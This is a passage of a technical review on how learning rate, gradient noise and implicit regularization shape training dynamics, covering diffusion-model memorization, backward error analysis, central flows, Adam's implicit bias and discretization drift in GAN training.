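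The same argument may explain why models copy duplicated images first. If an image occurs 100 times in the data, the region around it holds 100 times as much of the noisy data, so the corresponding curvature is 100 times higher and the model learns the image 100 times sooner. This fits *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, in which Carlini and colleagues found copies by searching for the most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set.

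### The role of repeated noise

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the slow directions to the way diffusion training reuses each example with different noise. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,y) = \nabla_\theta s(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta s(y),$$

which measures how much a gradient step at one input changes the output at another. The matrix of these values for all pairs of noisy training points governs how fast the network learns each pattern. Patterns with large eigenvalues come first. Such an order of learning is known as spectral bias.

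Suppose training uses $m$ noisy versions of each example. With $m = 1$, the problem is ordinary regression with noisy labels, and the matrix has a group of large eigenvalues that encode the global features of the data. With $m > 1$, the noisy points form clusters around the examples, and the matrix gains a second group of much smaller eigenvalues that encode the noise directions specific to each example. In the simplest case, where the number of examples $n$ is proportional to the dimension $d$, the large eigenvalues are of order $nm/d$ and the small ones are of order $m$. Their ratio is $n/d$, as in the random-feature model.

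This exact solution assumes the lazy regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely move and the kernel stays fixed. To test whether the idea extends to ordinary networks, Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets on CelebA with a penalty aimed only at the patterns in the second group, and found that it suppressed memorization. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between eigenvalues and copying times, because they intervened on the proposed cause.

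Another theory of the lazy regime, in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, distinguishes overfitting the training objective from copying training examples. The distinction matters when researchers infer memorization times from a gap between training and validation loss, because the gap shows overfitting but not necessarily copying. In the CelebA runs, the time until the gap opened and the time until copies appeared both grew in proportion to the number of images.

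### What the learning rate can change on a quadratic loss

An example with two parameters shows what these theories imply for the learning rate. Let $u$ stand for broad structure, with curvature 1, and $v$ for the details of a training image, with curvature 0.001:

$$L(u,v) = \tfrac12(u-1)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.001\,(v-1)^2.$$

Training starts at $u = v = 0$, and the only minimum is at $u = v = 1$, where the model has memorized the image. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in $u$ by $1-\eta$ and the error in $v$ by $1-0.001\eta$.

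| Learning rate | Steps until $u$ stays within 1 per cent of its target | Steps until $v$ is halfway to its target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 69,315 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 6,932 |
| 1 | 1 | 693 |
| 1.9 | 44 | 365 |

The learning rate times the number of steps in the last column is about 693 in every row. The rate changes how many steps memorization takes, but every run eventually reaches the same minimum. Runs with a rate above 2 diverge in $u$, so no learning rate lets gradient descent settle on the broad structure without the details.

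A learning rate close to the stability limit even shortens the useful period. At 1.9, $u$ overshoots its target at each step and takes as long to settle as it does at 0.1, while $v$ reaches the halfway point about 19 times sooner. This leaves about 320 steps between the two events in which to stop training, compared with about 6,900 at 0.1.

Likewise, for any quadratic loss with a single minimum, full-batch gradient descent reaches that minimum at every constant rate for which it converges. The random-feature loss is of this kind because the noise gives every direction some curvature. Even if some directions were flat, gradient descent would never move along them, so the solution would depend on the starting point but still not on the rate. A theory of gradient descent therefore needs a non-quadratic loss or noisy gradients to explain any effect of the learning rate beyond speed.

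The theorem of Wu and colleagues relies on a non-quadratic loss. In their network, training changes the biases as well as the outer weights. A jagged function needs large outer weights, which make the output very sensitive to the biases and so raise the sharpness. In the random-feature model, the inner weights and the curvature are fixed, so the copying solution is no sharper than any other.

The two explanations can both be true of the same network, even though memorization happens along directions of low curvature in the theories of training time, and the memorizing solution is at a sharp minimum in the stability theory. The weights may move slowly along flat directions at first, and the increasingly jagged function they produce may then make the loss sharper. The theory of Bonnaire and colleagues cannot describe this later sharpening because it fixes the inner weights and takes the learning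 rate to zero.

Gradient noise gives the rate a different kind of influence. If the gradient along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ has a random error of variance $s^2$, the parameter never settles and keeps fluctuating around the minimum with variance

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}.$$

For $s = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the typical fluctuation is about 0.002 in $u$ and 0.07 in $v$. At a rate of 1, it is 0.01 in $u$ and 0.22 in $v$. A high rate therefore blurs the details much more than the broad structure. The example exaggerates this effect because it assumes equal noise in both directions, whereas SGD noise is usually weaker in flat directions. A schedule that lowers the rate towards zero also removes the fluctuations.

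Experiments show that the learning rate affects more than training speed. In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 sweeps, memorization began later at higher learning rates, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Full-batch gradient descent on a quadratic loss would show no such delay. The sweeps used a deep network, mini-batches and Adam, and they do not show which of these caused the delay.

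### How dependence on one example builds up

Farghly and colleagues offer another way to analyze training time through stability bounds, which limit how much the learned score depends on any one training point. Their proof compares two runs that use the same random choices on data sets differing in one example. The runs stay identical until a mini-batch includes that example, which takes about $N/B$ steps on average with $N$ examples and batches of $B$. After that, the difference between the two networks can grow at every step, and it can grow faster with a larger step size.

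At larger step sizes, the resulting bound for $K$ steps of SGD is nearly proportional to $K/N$, so the number of steps can grow in proportion to the data set size $N$ while the bound stays about the same. This agrees with the measured growth of the memorization time, although the bound limits dependence and does not measure copying.

The bound applies only if the learning rate at step $k$ is at most a constant divided by $k$, a schedule that practitioners would find very slow. At that limit, the rates over a million steps add up to only about 14 times the initial rate. The bound therefore has little bearing on the long runs at a nearly constant rate in which copying appears.

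The second bound, which includes gradient noise, allows a constant rate. If we keep only the dependence on $\eta$, $K$ and $N$, the squared change in the score is at most of order

$$\frac1N\min\left\{A\,\eta^2K,\; e^{B/\eta}\right\},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive constants and $\eta$ is below some maximum. The first term grows with the number of steps, and the second is a ceiling on that growth. Raising the learning rate makes the first term grow faster but lowers the ceiling, while halving the rate squares the exponential in the ceiling.

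The ceiling exists because noise can cancel part of the difference that the changed example causes between the two runs. Each step adds a random movement proportional in size to the learning rate, and the proof pairs these movements so that, on average, they bring the runs back together. At a lower rate, these movements are smaller, so the difference can grow larger before they balance it.

Large learning rates could therefore help even if dependence on the training examples accumulates over steps. Larger steps let each example influence the network more strongly at first, but their noise erases past influence faster. Both effects concern upper bounds, so they show how a benefit could arise but not that it occurs in practice. The ceiling on dependence rests on a Gaussian approximation with noise in every direction that changes the network's output. The bounds also don't explain the better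 samples early in the CIFAR-10 runs, because the term that dominates early training gets worse as the learning rate rises.

### Whether architecture offers a rival explanation

The architectural explanation is that a network produces new images because of the kinds of function it learns easily. According to Marion and Wu, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* that convolutional networks naturally represent images with wave-like patterns that adapt to the shapes in them. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, emphasize that these networks process small patches and apply the same computation at every position. A network with these restrictions can combine patches from different training images into a new one.

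The architectural explanation is compatible with the one from training time, because U-Nets do copy when they train long enough on small data sets. Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces. Given the same starting noise, the models generated nearly identical images until the memorization time. Their outputs then diverged, and each model's images came to resemble its own training set. Since the architecture was the same throughout, it cannot by itself determine whether a model copies.

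Architecture can still influence what a model learns before that point and how long it takes to reach it. In the spectral theories, it determines the kernel, and the kernel determines which patterns have large eigenvalues. A convolutional network may first learn local patterns shared by many images and later learn the arrangement of a particular image. Marion and Wu likewise treat the explanations as complementary, because the architecture defines the available functions and the optimizer selects one of them.

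### What early stopping leaves unexplained

Marion and Wu consider it "largely resolved" why large diffusion models do not copy their training images. They attribute this to early stopping combined with a memorization time that grows in proportion to the number of training images. Practitioners need not stop early on purpose, since a large run usually ends when its computing budget runs out. If the CelebA rule of 300 steps per image held for a billion images, copying would begin after 300 billion steps, and even a model that memorized a thousand times faster would need 300 million steps.

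That extrapolation is to a data set about 30,000 times the size of the largest one in the CelebA experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable. Larger networks and Adam shorten the memorization time, and experimental results conflict on whether larger batches do. The estimate also treats all images alike, although models can memorize duplicated images much sooner. Still, the margin is so wide that training time is a convincing explanation for why large models rarely copy images that occur once in their data. No comparable evidence shows that the learning rate prevents copying in these models.

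Stopping training before memorization ensures novelty but not fidelity. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from an artificial grammar, where it is easy to check whether a generated string is valid. One version of the grammar takes about 4,000 training strings to learn. A model trained on 16,384 strings generated valid new strings before it began to copy, while the output of a model trained on 256 became valid only when it consisted of copies. When trained on too few examples of a harder grammar, the model learned the rules for short segments but never learned the rules that connect them. Stopping before memorization would have produced new strings that were invalid even though their short segments were correct.

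The main remaining question is therefore how the learning rate affects what a model learns before memorization. If the rate changed only the speed of training, fast and slow runs would pass through the same sequence of models, and their best models before memorization would be equally good. In the CIFAR-10 sweeps, the best model before memorization was better at higher rates, so a higher rate must have changed the path of training as well as its speed.

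## The penalty that each finite step adds to the loss

Backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations, is one way to describe how the learning rate changes the path of training. It finds a modified equation whose exact solution passes through the steps of a numerical method, instead of measuring how far those steps stray from the exact solution of the original equation. For gradient descent, the modified equation is a gradient flow on a slightly different loss, and the extra term in that loss describes the bias that finite steps introduce.

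### Deriving the modified loss

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used this technique to study gradient descent on neural networks. The derivation needs only a Taylor expansion. Start gradient descent and gradient flow at the same point $w$, and let the flow run for a time $\eta$. Its velocity is $-\nabla L$ and its acceleration is $H\nabla L$, where $H$ is the Hessian, so it arrives at

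$$w - \eta\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L + O(\eta^3).$$

Gradient descent arrives at $w - \eta\nabla L$. The two differ because the flow corrects its direction all the way along, while gradient descent keeps the gradient from the start of the step. To close the gap, we give the flow an extra velocity of $-\frac{\eta}{2}H\nabla L$, which cancels the term in $\eta^2$. Since $H\nabla L = \frac12\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, the corrected flow is

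$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla\left(L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the modified loss. One step of gradient descent ends within order $\eta^3$ of the gradient flow on this loss, compared with order $\eta^2$ for the flow on the original loss. The added term penalizes steep places on the loss surface, in proportion to the learning rate.

The expansion can include higher-order corrections. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) explains that corrections up to order $n$ leave an error of order $\eta^{n+2}$ per step, and that the full infinite series reproduces the step exactly.

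### Where the expansion breaks down

For a single parameter with $L = \frac12\lambda w^2$, the modified loss is $\frac12\lambda(1+\frac{\eta\lambda}{2})w^2$. The table gives the factor by which one step, or the equivalent time along each flow, multiplies $w$.

| $\eta\lambda$ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
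| 2.5 | −1.500 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At 0.2, the correction removes most of the error. At 2.5, gradient descent diverges but the modified flow predicts very fast convergence, so the analysis fails where the stability limit matters.

The expansion fails before gradient descent stops converging. To match gradient descent exactly, a flow would have to shrink $w$ at the rate $-\ln(1-\eta\lambda)/\eta$. The expansion is the power series of this logarithm, which converges only for $\eta\lambda$ below 1. When $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, gradient descent still converges, but it jumps across the minimum at every step, and a smooth one-dimensional flow can't cross a point where its velocity is zero. Cohen and colleagues mention a later flow that represents such jumps with complex numbers, though it still can't follow the long-term path at the edge of stability.

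### A different minimum, without any instability

On a quadratic with a single minimum, the penalty changes only the speed of training. When a loss has many minima, the penalty can also change which one training reaches. Barrett and Dherin's smallest example has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, whose product has to match a target. With a target of 1, the loss is $\frac12(1-ab)^2$, every point with $ab = 1$ is a minimum, and the sharpness there is $a^2+b^2$. The flattest minima have $a = b$.

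Gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so an unbalanced start leads to an unbalanced minimum. Each step of gradient descent multiplies this difference by $1-\eta^2(1-ab)^2$. From $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, gradient flow ends at a minimum with sharpness 8.2. Gradient descent ends at 7.9 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 6.4 with a rate of 0.2.

The stability limits at these two rates are 20 and 10, so gradient descent could have settled at any of the three minima. Its bias toward flatter ones here is therefore not due to stability. Most of the shift happens in the first two steps, while the error is large. Barrett and Dherin likewise expect the penalty to matter most at the start of training and less once the parameters have reached a flat region.

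The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, and Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss. The penalty can steer training towards one minimum instead of another, but it does not make a minimum unstable or help gradient descent escape from it.

### The early experiments

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared networks that fit the training data perfectly, each at the point in training when its test accuracy was highest. Networks trained at higher rates had smaller gradients, higher test accuracy and more resistance to random changes in their weights. These results agree with the theory, but they would also agree with a stability limit that keeps training out of sharp regions. Barrett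 and Dherin therefore added the penalty explicitly to the loss of a ResNet-18 image classifier, and its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 12 per cent.

Their derivation covers only the full batch. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to an epoch of $m$ mini-batches, each used once in random order. Earlier updates move the parameters and so change the gradients of later batches. On average over all orders, every pair of different batches contributes equally to this effect, but no batch ever follows itself. The missing self-terms give the modified loss

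$$L + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^m\|\nabla L_k\|^2 = L + \frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^m\|\nabla L_k-\nabla L\|^2,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on batch $k$. The last term penalizes the spread of the gradients between batches. In a large data set it is inversely proportional to the batch size, so for small batches the total penalty depends mainly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. This would explain the practical rule that doubling both leaves test accuracy about the same.

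Smith and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. Test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 1/64, which was 16 times the rate that gave the highest training accuracy. They then fixed the rate at 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss, replacing its $\eta$ with a separate coefficient. The best coefficient was also 1/64. With the penalty in place, a rate of 1/256 gave both the best training accuracy and the best test accuracy, so large steps lost most of their advantage.

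Another of their experiments separates step size from gradient noise by replacing each update with $n$ smaller updates on the same mini-batch. To first order, this leaves the total movement and its noise unchanged. After 400 epochs, the best test accuracy was 93.5 per cent with ordinary updates and 88.8 per cent with $n = 16$, although the smaller updates required 16 times as many gradient computations.

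These runs were far outside the theory's range. The theory requires the learning rate times the number of steps per epoch to be small, but with 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, that product is about 24. Smith and colleagues themselves call this assumption extreme and note that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates.

### What explicit penalties also change

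These two papers made the gradient penalty a leading explanation for the benefit of large learning rates, but later work on central flows weakened that explanation considerably. Cohen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with full-batch gradient descent and computed gradient flow and the modified flow alongside it. While training was stable, the modified flow was visibly closer to gradient descent, but plain gradient flow was already close. Once the sharpness reached $2/\eta$, neither flow stayed near the path of gradient descent. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow therefore arose at the edge of stability, where the expansion behind the modified flow doesn't apply.

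Cohen and colleagues also identified a confounder in the experiments with explicit penalties. Adding $\frac\tau4\|\nabla L\|^2$ to the loss makes the effective curvature greater, so gradient descent becomes unstable at a lower sharpness,

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+4\tau/\eta}-1}{\tau},$$

instead of $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.04$, the limit falls from 200 to 78, and the sharpness in their experiment did level off at about 78. An explicit penalty thus strengthens the stability effect as well.

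The formula gives a rough estimate of how much this matters for the test by Smith and colleagues. At their learning rate of 1/512, the limit without a penalty is 1,024. A penalty with coefficient 1/64 lowers it to about 304, most of the way to the limit of 128 at a rate of 1/64. These figures are only a guide, because mini-batch training does not follow the full-batch limit closely. Still, a small learning rate does not remove the confounder, and the improved accuracy could come from either effect. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the penalty would not help if one followed its flow accurately enough to avoid oscillation, but they have not shown this.

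The expansion is sound at small enough steps. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimated the strength of the penalty from how training departs from gradient flow, and recovered the value that Barrett and Dherin had derived. Their test confirms the size of the penalty but doesn't establish that it causes the higher test accuracy that goes with it.

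### Momentum and Adam

Momentum strengthens the penalty. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024) quotes the modified equation for gradient descent with momentum $\beta$. For runs that move equally fast along the flow, the penalty is $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ times its value without momentum, or 19 times at the common setting of $\beta = 0.9$. Cohen and colleagues found the gradient penalty negligible for plain gradient descent but accept that it may matter with momentum.

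Adam can reverse the sign. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, with memories set by $\beta$ and $\rho$, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. When the gradients are much larger than $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as they are for most of training, Cattaneo and colleagues find that full-batch Adam acts on the modified loss

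$$L + \frac\eta2\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}-\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\|\nabla L\|_1,$$

where $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. With the standard settings $\beta = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.999$, the bracket is $19 - 1999 = -1980$. The added term is negative, so it rewards large gradients.

The different memories of the two averages explain the sign. Suppose that training moves into a flatter region and the gradients shrink. The averages in the numerator and denominator are then both too large because they are out of date. The error in the numerator lengthens the step, and the error in the denominator shortens it. With the standard settings, the denominator's memory is about a hundred times longer, so the step is shorter overall and Adam moves more slowly towards regions of small gradients. If $\beta$ exceeds $\rho$, Adam is biased towards small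 gradients instead. The same happens if $\varepsilon$ is large compared with the squared gradients, as it can be late in training, because Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

Cattaneo and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam and found that test accuracy was worse where their formula predicts a stronger reward for large gradients. However, the term is not a small correction, which is a reason for caution. At a learning rate of 0.001 and standard settings, its coefficient is about −1.

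The result is relevant to the CIFAR-10 sweeps by Marion and Wu, which also used Adam. If Adam ran with its standard settings and the full-batch formula still applied with mini-batches, a higher learning rate would have rewarded large gradients more strongly. The gradient penalty is therefore a poor explanation for the better samples at higher rates.

### Central flows

At the edge of stability, Cohen and colleagues give up on following individual steps and describe the average path. Suppose gradient descent swings back and forth along the sharpest direction $u$ by a displacement $x$ around a slowly moving centre $\bar w$. Expanding the gradient to one order more than usual gives

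$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,u + \frac{x^2}{2}\nabla S(\bar w),$$

where $S$ is the sharpness. Over many steps the middle term averages to zero, because $x$ is as often positive as negative. The last term does not, because $x^2$ is never negative. The centre therefore follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. (In this equation one unit of time is one step, and $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the noise level of a diffusion model.) The swings act as a penalty on sharpness.

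Nobody has to track the swings to find their size. In experiments the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$, and only one value of $\sigma^2$ holds it there:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

This is the balance point of the cycle described for one-dimensional regression, where the oscillations lower the sharpness exactly as fast as ordinary descent raises it. When several directions oscillate at once, as they often do, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$. If no direction is unstable, the penalty is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

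The central flow is equivalent to gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. A higher learning rate makes training move faster and shrinks this region, but only the shrinking changes the path. The central flow's penalty on sharpness is only as strong as needed to keep the sharpness at the limit, whereas the gradient penalty has a fixed strength of $\eta/4$.

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow by informal reasoning and tested it on six architectures, including convolutional networks, Transformers and the sequence model Mamba. Most of the training sets had 1,000 examples. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent in weight space, gave nearly the same outputs and predicted the size of the swings, while gradient flow followed a different path. The loss along the central flow always falls, even when the actual loss keeps jumping.

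The match is worse at higher learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks with ReLUs. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network by full-batch gradient descent at five learning rates. The typical sharpness during the hovering phase was between 0.90 and 1.62 times $2/\eta$, and the ratio rose with the learning rate. A central flow that holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$ would therefore have the wrong amount of regularization in such runs.

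Central flows do not yet cover momentum or mini-batches, and Cohen and colleagues are not sure that SGD oscillates around any deterministic path. They also make no claim about generalization.

### Fresh noise in score matching

No one appears to have published a modified loss or a central flow for denoising score matching. *Fast Diffusion Probabilistic Model Sampling through the lens of Backward Error Analysis* (2023) applies backward error analysis to the sampling steps of diffusion models, not the training steps.

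Two other papers study how gradient descent learns the score of Gaussian data, which is linear, so the training loss is quadratic. *From Score Matching to Diffusion* (2025) derives the covariance of the parameter error that SGD leaves at a constant learning rate. In *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026), the learning rate affects the estimated covariance mainly through its product with the number of steps, and only in directions where the training data do not vary. There, training on noisy data regularizes the estimate no more than training on clean data and stopping early. Because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, gradient descent cannot favor flat solutions in either model.

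The penalty on the full gradient is zero at every minimum of the score matching loss, including the one where the model copies the training data. This suggests that the penalty could improve the path training takes but cannot prevent training from ending at that minimum.

Only part of the penalty on the spread between batches carries over. Smith and colleagues obtain this penalty because each batch comes up exactly once per epoch. Training images recur in this way, but the noise is new every time. If we repeat their calculation with independent noise, the spread between images remains, but the spread caused by the noise drops out of the average at this order.

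Noise can also act as the swings do in a central flow, by keeping the parameters in motion around their average path. Suppose the gradient noise has covariance $cH$, so that it is stronger in sharper directions, as the work on stochastic thermodynamics found for score matching. The parameters then fluctuate with a variance of about $\eta c/2$ in every direction, and averaging over these fluctuations gives

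$$L + \frac{\eta c}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This is a heuristic calculation and not a theorem. It suggests a preference for flat solutions that grows with the learning rate and does not require training to reach the edge of stability.

Near an exact fit, $c$ is roughly proportional to the remaining loss, so the strength of this effect depends on the noise level. For training points at −1 and 1, without shrinking, the smallest possible loss at $\sigma = 1$ is about 0.45, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. At $\sigma = 0.2$, it is about 0.0006, compared with 25 for the zero network. Fresh noise therefore keeps individual gradients from vanishing at high noise levels. At low noise levels, which determine whether the model copies, almost nothing remains to disturb an exact fit.

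This effect would do little to keep a network trained at a single low noise level from copying its training examples. But practical models use the same weights at all noise levels, so gradient noise from the high levels also moves the weights that determine the score at the low ones. Farghly and colleagues give some support to the idea that this noise helps. Their upper bound on how much the learned score depends on any one training example rises exponentially with the number of noise draws per example in each step, because averaging over more draws reduces the gradient noise. Nobody has calculated whether the noise shared across levels is strong enough to prevent copying.

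## Generative adversarial networks: when the finite step does harm

When training minimizes a single loss, finite steps add a gradient penalty that favors regions where the loss is less steep. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead train two networks with opposed losses, and finite steps can push this training away from the solution.

### Two players circling a solution

A GAN's generator turns random noise into images, and its discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an image is real. Let $x$ stand for the generator's parameters and $y$ for the discriminator's. In the original version, both networks train on the same quantity:

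$$E(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-D)].$$

The discriminator takes gradient steps that raise $E$, and the generator takes steps that lower it. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Its solution is an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own parameters.

The simplest such game has $E = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are single numbers and the equilibrium is at (0, 0). The gradient flow is $dx/dt = -y$ and $dy/dt = x$, which circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. If both players instead take a gradient step at the same moment, the updates are

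$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t,$$

and each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$. The step follows the tangent of the circle, so it always lands slightly outside. At a learning rate of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent per step, and the distance itself grows by about 64 per cent in 100 steps. At 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps to go equally far along the flow, and the distance grows by only 5 per cent. The divergence therefore comes entirely from the finite step, and lowering the learning rate slows it but never stops it.

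In practice, GAN training usually alternates. The discriminator moves first, and the generator then responds to the new $y$:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_{t+1}.$$

These updates keep $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$ exactly constant. With a starting point of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026. Alternating steps therefore circle the equilibrium, as the flow does.

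Most games also have some curvature that pulls the players inward. For $E = xy + 0.05x^2 - 0.05y^2$, the flow spirals into the equilibrium, but simultaneous steps do so only at learning rates below about 0.198. If the loss had the same curvature of 0.1 and no rotation, the stability limit would allow rates up to 20. Rosca's thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, derives the general condition, which Mescheder and colleagues had found earlier by another route. Suppose the flow approaches the equilibrium at rate $a$ while rotating at rate $b$. Simultaneous steps then converge if

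$$\eta < \frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Without rotation, this is the familiar limit of 2 divided by the curvature. In the plain $xy$ game, $a$ is zero, so no learning rate is small enough.

### Self terms and interaction terms

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, extended backward error analysis, the technique behind the single-loss penalty, to two players. In a game, a player's gradient changes along the flow because both players move. Correcting for a player's own movement gives the usual penalty on its own gradient norm, which they call the self term. Correcting for the opponent's movement gives an interaction term. Its sign is reversed, because the opponent climbs $E$ while the player descends it. With simultaneous updates and equal learning rates, the modified losses are

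$$\tilde L_{\text{gen}} = E + \frac\eta4\|\nabla_x E\|^2 - \frac\eta4\|\nabla_y E\|^2,$$

$$\tilde L_{\text{disc}} = -E + \frac\eta4\|\nabla_y E\|^2 - \frac\eta4\|\nabla_x E\|^2.$$

Each modified loss penalizes the player's own gradient and rewards a larger gradient for the opponent.

In the $xy$ game, only the interaction terms affect the dynamics. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $y$, which the generator cannot change, so its self term has no effect. Its interaction term is $-\eta x^2/4$, which falls as $x$ moves away from zero, and the discriminator's does the same for $y$. The two interaction terms make the squared distance from the origin grow by a factor of $e^{\eta^2}$ per step. At a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is 1.01005, close to the actual 1.01.

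With alternating updates and equal rates, the generator's interaction term changes sign and becomes a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. In the $xy$ game, the penalty pulls $x$ inward while $y$ still drifts outward, and the two effects cancel over a full circle.

The signs also change if both players minimize the same loss, for example when they are two halves of one classifier. The table assumes equal learning rates and shows how the interaction term of the player that moves second affects the first player's gradient norm.

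| Losses | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Opposed | Raises it | Lowers it |

Rosca and colleagues tested the shared-loss case by splitting an MNIST digit classifier into two parts. As the formula predicts, updating the parts alternately led to larger gradients and less stable training than updating them simultaneously. The finite-step effect can therefore help or harm, depending on how the losses are related and on the order of the updates. A diffusion model is usually one network trained on one loss, with all its parameters updated together, so it has no such harmful interaction term.

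### Cancelling the effect in image models

Rosca and colleagues then trained GANs on CIFAR-10, using the architectures of spectrally normalized GANs, a 2018 design, with millions of parameters in each network. To isolate the effect of the finite step, they used SGD without momentum. They measured quality by the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier recognises each generated image clearly and finds many different classes among them. The same networks trained with Adam reached a score of 7.5. The learning curves show the best tenth of runs from a sweep over learning rates and random seeds.

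Simultaneous updates did substantially worse than alternating ones. With equal learning rates for the two players, simultaneous gradient descent also did worse than a Runge–Kutta method, which follows the flow much more closely because it combines gradients from four points in each step. Departing from the flow was therefore harmful overall in these runs.

They cancelled only the harmful part, the interaction terms, by adding $\frac\eta4\|\nabla_y E\|^2$ to the generator's loss and $\frac\eta4\|\nabla_x E\|^2$ to the discriminator's. In the $xy$ game at a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium then grows by about 0.1 per cent over 100 steps, down from 64 per cent. With twice the coefficient, the distance shrinks by 39 per cent.

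On CIFAR-10, cancelling the interaction terms greatly improved simultaneous training. The best runs performed about as well as the Runge–Kutta method and matched Adam's peak score, though they needed more steps than Adam. Their scores did not decline late in training as Adam's did, but they varied more between random seeds. The improvement held across the sweep as a whole, but not necessarily at each learning rate.

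This explicit regularizer cancels an implicit effect, so its strength has to be set according to the learning rate. Explicit regularizers usually add to an implicit one or replace it. An earlier method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds the same terms with a fixed coefficient of ½, but exact cancellation at a learning rate of 0.01 requires 0.0025. The fixed coefficient gave worse results, and changing it strongly affected training.

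Rosca and colleagues also tested a stronger self term by cancelling the interaction terms and doubling the self terms. Training could improve on plain simultaneous descent, but it did worse than with cancellation alone. The Runge–Kutta method, which removes both kinds of term, did about as well as cancelling only the interaction terms. The self term, a penalty on a player's own gradient that Barrett and Dherin consider beneficial in ordinary training, therefore brought no visible benefit here. These results cover stability and image quality but not memorization, because the Inception Score does not detect copies of training images.

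With alternating updates, there was less to gain from cancelling the interaction terms. Cancelling both could make training worse, which makes sense if the generator's term already helps. Cancelling only the discriminator's term made the results less sensitive to the learning rates.

### Unequal learning rates and other losses

In the 2021 analysis, the generator's interaction term under alternating updates is

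$$\frac{2\eta_{\text{disc}}-\eta_{\text{gen}}}{4}\,\|\nabla_y E\|^2,$$

which penalizes the discriminator's gradient only if the discriminator's learning rate is more than half the generator's. The experiments seemed to confirm this. Alternating training did best at ratios above one half, while simultaneous training showed no such advantage.

Rosca's 2023 thesis revises this interpretation. In the first derivation, the flow runs for a different length of time for each player. In an alternative derivation, it runs for the same time for both, which makes the generator's term a penalty at every ratio. The two derivations are equally accurate over a single step, and the thesis does not establish which is better over many steps.

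The $xy$ game supports the second version over the first. In this game, alternating steps stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium at any ratio of the learning rates, as long as neither rate is very large. The first version, continued over many steps, predicts a spiral whenever the rates differ. The better results at higher ratios may therefore have another cause, such as a discriminator that keeps up with the generator more easily.

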